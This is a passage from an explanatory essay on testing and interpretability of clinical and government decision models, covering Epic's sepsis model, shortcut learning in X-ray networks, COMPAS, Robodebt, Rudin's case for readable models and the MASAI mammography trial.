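Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and didn't accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

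The model also used antibiotics as an input, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, and the order raises the patient's score at 2:15. If a test counts that score as a correct prediction, the model will look accurate, even though the score only reflects what the doctor already suspected. Mrs Hall's model used the hour of her blood test in much the same way.

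Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. Epic's range came from three sites. Even with a perfect definition of sepsis, a cancer centre could not have used that range to predict how well the model would work there.

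### What Epic changed, and what later tests found

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first was a regression with fixed coefficients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second combines many decision trees, trains on the hospital's own records and uses the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition didn't exist when the company developed the first model, and that doctors from leading health care organisations helped choose it for the second.

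Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 2026, on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. For a fair comparison, they set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerted encounters with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

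The second version did better at all four sites, and at three of them its AUC was at least as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. But most alerts were still false. The figures in the table also cover only the first alert for each encounter. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and only sepsis within the next 12 hours counts as a success, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. A hospital that asks a supplier what share of alerts are right also needs to ask how the supplier counts alerts and successes.

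The sites still differed a lot, although each had tuned the model to its own records. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or get far more alarms than it expected. At Michigan, only 13% of alerts were right, about the same as in the 2021 study, though the new version caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the studies defined sepsis differently. The model also gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases.

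The test may also overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, so a patient may be counted as a case partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. But all four sites were already using version 1 alerts, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of alerts in general. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

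The improvement is some evidence against the claim that opacity is the root of the problem. The first version was the same kind of model as the American credit score, so it was opaque only because it was secret. The second version is also proprietary, and it is much harder to follow even for someone who has the whole model, yet it is more accurate. The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that complexity helped, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and trained the model locally at the same time.

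### Shortcuts that a similar test cannot reveal

A mismatch between the test and the setting where a model is used can be hard to notice because the model may do well on the test for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a clue that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A takes in many severely ill patients, and 300 of its X-rays show pneumonia. At Hospital B, only ten do. A model trained on these X-rays learns to recognise the label that Hospital A prints in the corner and gives every X-ray from there a high pneumonia score, whatever the lungs look like.

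The developer now tests the model on new X-rays in the same proportions, comparing pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. In 57% of pairs, the first comes from Hospital A and the second from Hospital B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 42%, both come from the same hospital, so the scores are tied and count as half right. In the remaining 1%, the model gets the order wrong. The AUC is 0.57 + 0.42/2 = 0.78. At a third hospital, where no X-ray carries the label, every patient gets the same score and the AUC falls to 0.5.

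Collecting ten times as many X-rays from the two hospitals would not expose the fault, because the label would predict pneumonia just as well in the larger test. The developer would have to break the link between the label and pneumonia, for example by testing within one hospital at a time or at a hospital that supplied no training data.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two systems but only 0.82 on images from the third. Sorting the test images from the first two systems by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The networks could also identify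 an image's hospital system almost perfectly, so they could score well partly by recognizing where an image came from. In three of five comparisons, performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals.

During the pandemic, many groups built models to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained such models for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They found that the models did very well on new images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Models trained on a dataset from a single region had the same problem, although the researchers had expected such a dataset to contain fewer misleading clues.

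Removing the obvious clues may not stop a model from detecting where an image came from. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt in which researchers cropped the images to the lungs, but the models still detected the source. The researchers suggest that the X-ray machine in a COVID-19 ward may leave a recognisable signature, or that sicker patients lie down for the X-ray while others stand.

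Even a simple model can use a shortcut. Epic's first sepsis model was a regression, and it could use a doctor's prescription as a clue. But shortcuts are harder to find in a complex model. Anyone who read the regression's list of inputs would have seen antibiotics on it, whereas a neural network can use the hospital as a clue without listing it as an input. Its developers may therefore publish a misleading test result in good faith. In both cases, a test on outside data would have revealed that something was wrong, even to a tester who couldn't see inside the model.

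### How often do authorised devices have better tests?

A prospective study, which follows patients forward from its start, is usually stronger evidence than a test on old records because it shows how a system works with the data available when it is used. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) looked for such studies in the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI devices it had listed by August 2024.

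| What the FDA's documents report | Devices |
|---|---|
| Prospective study, randomised | 12 |
| Prospective study, not randomised | 41 |
| Study of past cases | 193 |
| Study of unspecified design | 259 |
| No clinical study | 218 |
| No information | 180 |

The documents identified a prospective study for only 53 devices (6%). The true share could be higher, because the documents often omit the study design. A prospective study can take place at the hospital that supplied the training data, so these 53 devices did not necessarily have an external test.

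In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of every device authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication from a trial, and three had been in trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. These are almost certainly undercounts, because the researchers relied on links in the FDA's summaries and automated searches. They found fewer devices with registered trials than Windecker and colleagues had found with prospective studies, even though their list was about 50% longer. The title is therefore too strong, since three is only the number of tested devices the researchers could find. Even so, a doctor who wants to know whether a device helps patients would have the same difficulty finding trials.

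Weak evidence at the time of authorisation may be a warning sign. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of the gap may have other causes. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, the modelled risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality because somebody has to notice a fault first, so a device that nobody tests can keep making mistakes without being recalled.

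### COMPAS: a secret score in court

In medicine, secrecy, complexity and poor testing often occur together. Two cases from government help to separate them.

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the program's weights as a trade secret.

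The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the defendant's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to produce his COMPAS scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that reports containing COMPAS scores must carry warnings. One warning is that secrecy prevents disclosure of how the program weighs its inputs. Another is that the program compares defendants with a national sample, and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The court did note that a New York study had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory there.

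Secrecy and the lack of a local test were separate problems. Wisconsin had the scores and the criminal records, so it could have compared them without knowing the weights. Journalists at ProPublica did this in Florida in 2016, using the scores of more than 7,000 people and checking who had been arrested again. Even if Northpointe had published the weights, the court would still not have known how many Wisconsin defendants rated high-risk reoffend.

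Publication would also have let Loomis see how much each answer counted and argue that some should not count at all. It would not have required a simpler model, because according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score for violence is a weighted sum of items such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence.

The court's warnings address unjustified trust directly, but they give the judge no way to correct the score. A judge who reads that nobody has validated COMPAS in her state still doesn't know whether to treat "high risk" as medium risk or to ignore it.

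### Robodebt: a simple formula that was wrong

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that was easy to check to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had figures for the whole year. The scheme divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

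This works only for people with a steady income. Suppose Ms Tran earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and correctly receives the full benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The formula spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 would entitle her to only A$100 a fortnight. The scheme therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

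The government sent such people letters and expected them to prove the figure wrong, often with payslips that were several years old. The early letters didn't properly explain the averaging, so many recipients could not tell where it came from. If someone gave up and paid, the payment would have looked the same as the recovery of a real debt.

Officials, by contrast, understood the method. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. It conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal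 commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

A basic validation would have exposed the error before the first letter went out. Officials could have calculated benefits fortnight by fortnight for several hundred people with complete payslips and compared the results with those based on averages. The formula was simple enough to make this test easy, but that did not ensure that anyone ran it or acted on the warnings.

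Robodebt is only partly comparable to decision support, because it often raised debts without an officer reviewing them. It therefore provides little evidence about whether officers trust simple formulas too much. It does show that a readable method can stay in use for years after experts have pointed out its fault, if the people it harms can't contest it effectively and the people in charge have reasons to continue.

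### Which steps does the evidence support?

The mismatch between the developer's test and the place of use has the strongest support. The sepsis model and the X-ray networks both did worse elsewhere, and in each case researchers could say why. Whether secrecy makes the mismatch worse is less clear. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's own figures with independent tests for several of its proprietary models:

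| Epic model | Epic's AUC | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five come from the same company, but the gap between the two figures ranges from 0.01 to 0.15, so secrecy alone can't explain why the gaps differ. The size of each gap is uncertain because some of the averages rest on only two or three studies, and a few of those studies covered special groups such as cancer patients. The comparison also lacks a set of openly published models, tested in the same way by developers and outsiders, that would settle the matter.

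Hospitals seem to rely on developers' tests. A study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. More hospitals have done so since. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used a model from the supplier of their record software. Opacity may discourage testing, but money and expertise could explain this difference just as well. A hospital that can build a model also has the staff to test one, and richer hospitals tested more too.

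The Michigan researchers could do their study despite the secrecy because they needed only the scores and the patients' records, but secrecy made the fault harder to anticipate. If Epic had published the inputs and the definition of sepsis in 2018, outsiders could have questioned the use of antibiotics and billing codes immediately. Instead, the first large independent study appeared three years after the release. That delay is probably the clearest harm from secrecy in this case, although nobody can know whether hospitals would have listened to them.

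Earlier evidence supports the claim that users see too few outcomes to correct a bad system, since treatment can hide whether an alarm was right. But users of the sepsis model did notice its false alarms. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. These doctors trusted the alarm too little to act on it even when it was right, so the trust that mattered was the hospital's when it installed the software.

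The claim that people then take wide use as evidence of quality has the weakest support. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a replacement. These organisations may have trusted it, but they may also have kept it because it came with their software, because replacing it takes work, or because nobody looked at its alerts any more. Researchers could test the claim by asking purchasing committees to assess the same model, telling half of them that 700 hospitals use it, and checking whether those committees ask for less evidence.

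Robodebt therefore shows that the failure can occur without opacity, and the deterioration model shows that opacity doesn't always produce it. Opacity makes faults harder to anticipate and explain, and if the model is complex, it can hide them from the developer as well. A hospital can still interrupt the process without seeing inside the model, by running the system on its own patients with the alerts switched off and comparing the scores with what happens. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model this way, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

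## Should high-stakes systems be readable, or is thorough testing enough?

A hospital can test a system on its own patients without knowing how it works. Researchers disagree about whether testing is enough when the decision concerns treatment, a loan or prison. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it isn't, and that developers should build readable models for such decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

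### Why Rudin rejects explained black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the two always gave the same output, the explanation could replace the original. So when the original can't be made simpler without changing its output, any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about it. An explanation that agrees with the original for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient is in.

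An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but misdescribe how the model calculates them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, and in American data both are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. Used as an explanation, it would attribute a black defendant's high score to his race, even though the first model never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, so the apparent effect of race may come from their model's poor fit.

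The argument about imitation doesn't rule out explanations that are true but partial. "The estimate falls to 9% if the blood test was ordered at 10 a.m." is true of Mrs Hall's model and much simpler than the model itself. Rudin replies that partial explanations often leave out what matters. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a husky, the first for the label "Siberian husky" and the second for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because a heat map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

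Running the model on changed inputs avoids that problem, but it shows only the effects of the changes somebody thinks to try. The engineer who tested Mrs Hall's model had to suspect that the time of the blood test mattered before he could check it. If the model had been a short list of weights, he would have seen the time of the test there.

### A score that a reader can compute

Rudin's example of a readable model is a points score for the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A program called RiskSLIM chose the questions and the points from data.

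| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

To get the percentages, one subtracts 1 from the total and applies the same formula as for the credit score.

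Mr Doyle is 23 and has three prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local noise ordinance. He gets one point for having at least two arrests, one for the ordinance arrest and one for his age. His total is 3, which corresponds to a risk of 88.1%. If the ordinance arrest belongs to another man with the same name, he can show that his risk should be 73.1%. His lawyer can object that the score drops by a point on a man's 25th birthday, or that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. The judge can see that the score leaves out how serious the current crime is, and consider it separately. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out too, and many judges may not know.

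A short score also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each input wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% of forms for a five-item score.

Finding a good short score is hard work for a computer, because there are so many possible combinations of items and points. For a related kind of model, a list of if-then rules, the program looks for the list with the smallest value of

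(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier, but Rudin says the resulting scores tend to be less accurate.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Models that are easier to understand sometimes predict less well, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Many people assume this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, which Rudin calls a myth, at least for tables of data in which each column means something, such as age or number of arrests.

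She cites a list of three rules that used only age, sex and number of prior offences, and predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS did. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its accuracy isn't hard to match. But she adds that standard machine-learning methods also do about as well as readable ones at predicting reoffending. She also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-score company FICO required entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well on the data, and one won a prize.

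Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Readable results improved accuracy much more, because the researchers could notice errors in the data, correct them and train again.

Rudin argues that these results arise because a limited amount of data usually can't single out one best model. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and the best model misclassifies 150 of them. Models that misclassify 152 or 155 are practically as good, and there may be a huge number of them. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, but Rudin says only that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models. If the pattern in the data is complicated, every model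 that fits it well may be complicated too.

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's position. A single pixel means nothing, so nobody can write a points score for a photograph. She describes a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, for example a head with the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. The network uses these comparisons to classify the bird, so they aren't a post hoc explanation, and she reports that it was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. But it is only partly readable, because a deep network still computes how similar two heads are. A user can see which sparrow the bird was compared with, but not which features made the heads count as similar.

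### How reading a model exposed the asthma problem

The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma is the best-known example of a fault that people found by reading a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case in full. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

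Another of the project's methods produced readable rules, and one of these revealed the asthma pattern, which arose because hospitals usually gave patients with asthma intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

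Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a readable model that can follow curves as well as straight lines. It adds up separate terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, that a person can view on a graph. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, and appears as a coloured grid. The dataset had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and the model used ten pairs, so there were 56 graphs to read. The researchers also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table shows the AUC of each method.

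| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models did as well as the opaque ones, or slightly better. These results are from 2015, so a hospital choosing a model now would have to repeat the comparison with current methods.

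The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can repair this by removing the asthma term, which sets its contribution to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose a patient's other terms give log-odds of −2.2, a 10% risk, and the asthma term contributes −0.3. The model then estimates a risk of 7.6%. Removing the term raises the estimate to 10%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the estimate to 13%.

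The data can't show which of these repairs is right, because most patients with asthma received intensive care and nobody knows how many would have died without it. Removing the term may not be enough if related inputs, such as wheezing, carry part of the same pattern.

The graphs also showed a suspiciously lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because such patients get help sooner. An odd gap in the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the dataset contained no values between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

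A test on past records would not have exposed the asthma problem. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, so a corrected model would have scored slightly worse. A trial in which hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit could have exposed the problem, but only after hospitals had sent some patients with asthma home, and the overall result might still have hidden the harm. Suppose 10,000 patients take part, and 800 of them have asthma. The death rate among those 800 rises from 5% to 10%, which is 40 more deaths. Among the other 9,200, better decisions reduce the death rate from 11% to 10%, which is 92 fewer deaths. The trial would show 52 fewer deaths overall, and researchers would find the harm only if they counted the patients with asthma separately.

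This is the best argument for readable models, but it has limits, because a readable model shows only the faults it has learned itself. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based system of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed the patterns involving them until the additive model showed them. The neural networks had probably learned these patterns too.

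Someone also has to know what the model is for, because the same asthma term can be acceptable in one use and need repair in another. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model works well for health insurers and needs repair only before it guides treatment.

A model can be readable in principle but too long to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms, so they listed the ones that contributed most to each patient's prediction. A doctor can use such a list, and it is accurate because it comes from the model's own calculation. But nobody is likely to check the graphs of all 4,000 terms for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

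### People who could see the model

The experts who found the asthma term knew a lot about pneumonia and had time to study the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model also helps ordinary users with one case at a time. The four experiments involved 3,800 people in total, all in the United States and recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk.

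In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had the help of a linear regression that used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and they saw its prediction either with or without its weights. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded prediction, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it.

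For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed their model's predictions far more accurately than the other groups did. But for ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. This made their estimates less accurate, because the model's estimates were better than their own.

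The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both groups deviated from the model's price for it by similar amounts, but those who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the actual price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

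In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned that there was a model, and this time seeing the weights did no harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people in the earlier experiments from noticing the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the combination was unusual. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the weights again did worse at correcting the model, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were.

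These experiments are evidence against the belief that users who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. They aren't evidence against Rudin's claim that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, or against the experts' use of the pneumonia model. Seeing the model's weights distracted participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, but the researchers used the same weights to find the unusual apartments for their test. They saw that the model gave bathrooms a large weight and worked out which apartments it would overprice, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

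The participants were lay people using one regression to estimate prices, so doctors or loan officers might do better. But a supplier that offers a readable model as a safeguard in patient care has to test that claim with users, just as it would for a heat map.

### The argument that testing is enough

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could fully explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, cites aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still not fully understood. Doctors were right to use these drugs because studies had shown that they worked, whereas theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London concludes that it can be a mistake to prefer a less accurate system because people can explain it, and that a system needs careful validation for the specific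 task it will perform.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that people are justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if the process that produces its results is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence of reliability: checks that the program does what its designers intended and matches reality, tests of whether small changes upset its results, its record in earlier use, and the judgment of experts. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it, because a reliable diagnosis doesn't by itself settle what a doctor should do for a patient.

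As Epic's first sepsis model showed, an algorithm's record in earlier use is good evidence only if somebody has measured the outcomes.

Two other research groups agreed with Rudin about post hoc explanations in 2021 papers but drew a different conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heat map may mark part of a lung without showing what the model found there, and people tend to assume it found what they would have looked for themselves. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that explanations generated by a second model give users a false sense of understanding. Both groups recommend thorough validation and would allow an opaque model that has passed good enough tests,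 whereas Rudin would replace it.

The comparison with drugs has weak points. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital and every year, but a model may depend on local habits, such as when staff order blood tests, and its developer may change it with an update. Drugs also have to pass trials before doctors can prescribe them, whereas few authorised AI devices have a prospective study on record, so the argument that testing is enough applies only to those few.

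### The MASAI trial

The strongest test of an opaque system so far is MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains. Transpara is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so nobody can read its calculation.

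*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and they include cancers that the screening missed. The detection rates in the table's first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

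| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that screening with AI is not much worse than screening without it, which the researchers defined in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI screening met the criterion because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have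 an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' statement that the study was "not powered to show superiority". The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the interval cancer rate doesn't show how many are of each kind.

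The trial measured what happened to women when radiologists worked with the program, which tests of the software alone can't do, and it didn't require anyone to explain the program's scores. Its results include the effects of any cases in which radiologists wrongly believed the program or ignored it when it was right. If automation bias caused radiologists to miss cancers, those cancers are among the 82 interval cancers in the AI group.

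However, the trial didn't compare Transpara with a readable model, so it can't show that the program had to be opaque.

### Other populations, later versions and the individual case

The MASAI trial covered one AI program, one manufacturer's mammography machines and one round of screening at four sites in Sweden. Hall reports that the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. Results from elsewhere are encouraging but not directly comparable. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, as is normal there. The detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The review combines this study with MASAI and another Swedish trial, but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

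The software has also changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. The new version was better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 for cancers found at screening or within the next two years, compared with 0.908 for the old one.

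The new version raised 81 of the 937 cancers to the top score of 10, but it lowered 35 others from 10. Under MASAI's rule, those 35 mammograms would have had one reader instead of two. The new version was no better for interval cancers, with 23 rising to 10 and 24 dropping below it. It also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, 31% instead of 25%.

Anyone could compare the old and new versions of a points score line by line and see whose risk would change. To compare two versions of a neural network, somebody has to run both on stored cases with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did. That is much cheaper than another trial of 106,000 women, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

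A trial also can't show whether the woman whose mammogram a radiologist is reading has cancer. In the Norwegian data, about 6% of examinations with the old version's top score belonged to women who had cancer, found at screening or within two years. The radiologist has to look at the marked area to judge whether this woman is likely to be one of them. A readable score doesn't settle the individual case either. Mr Doyle's 88.1% is a figure for people with his total, and he may be one of the 12% whom the police don't arrest again. But he can see which facts about him the score used and bring up any it left out.

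### Which tasks favour which position

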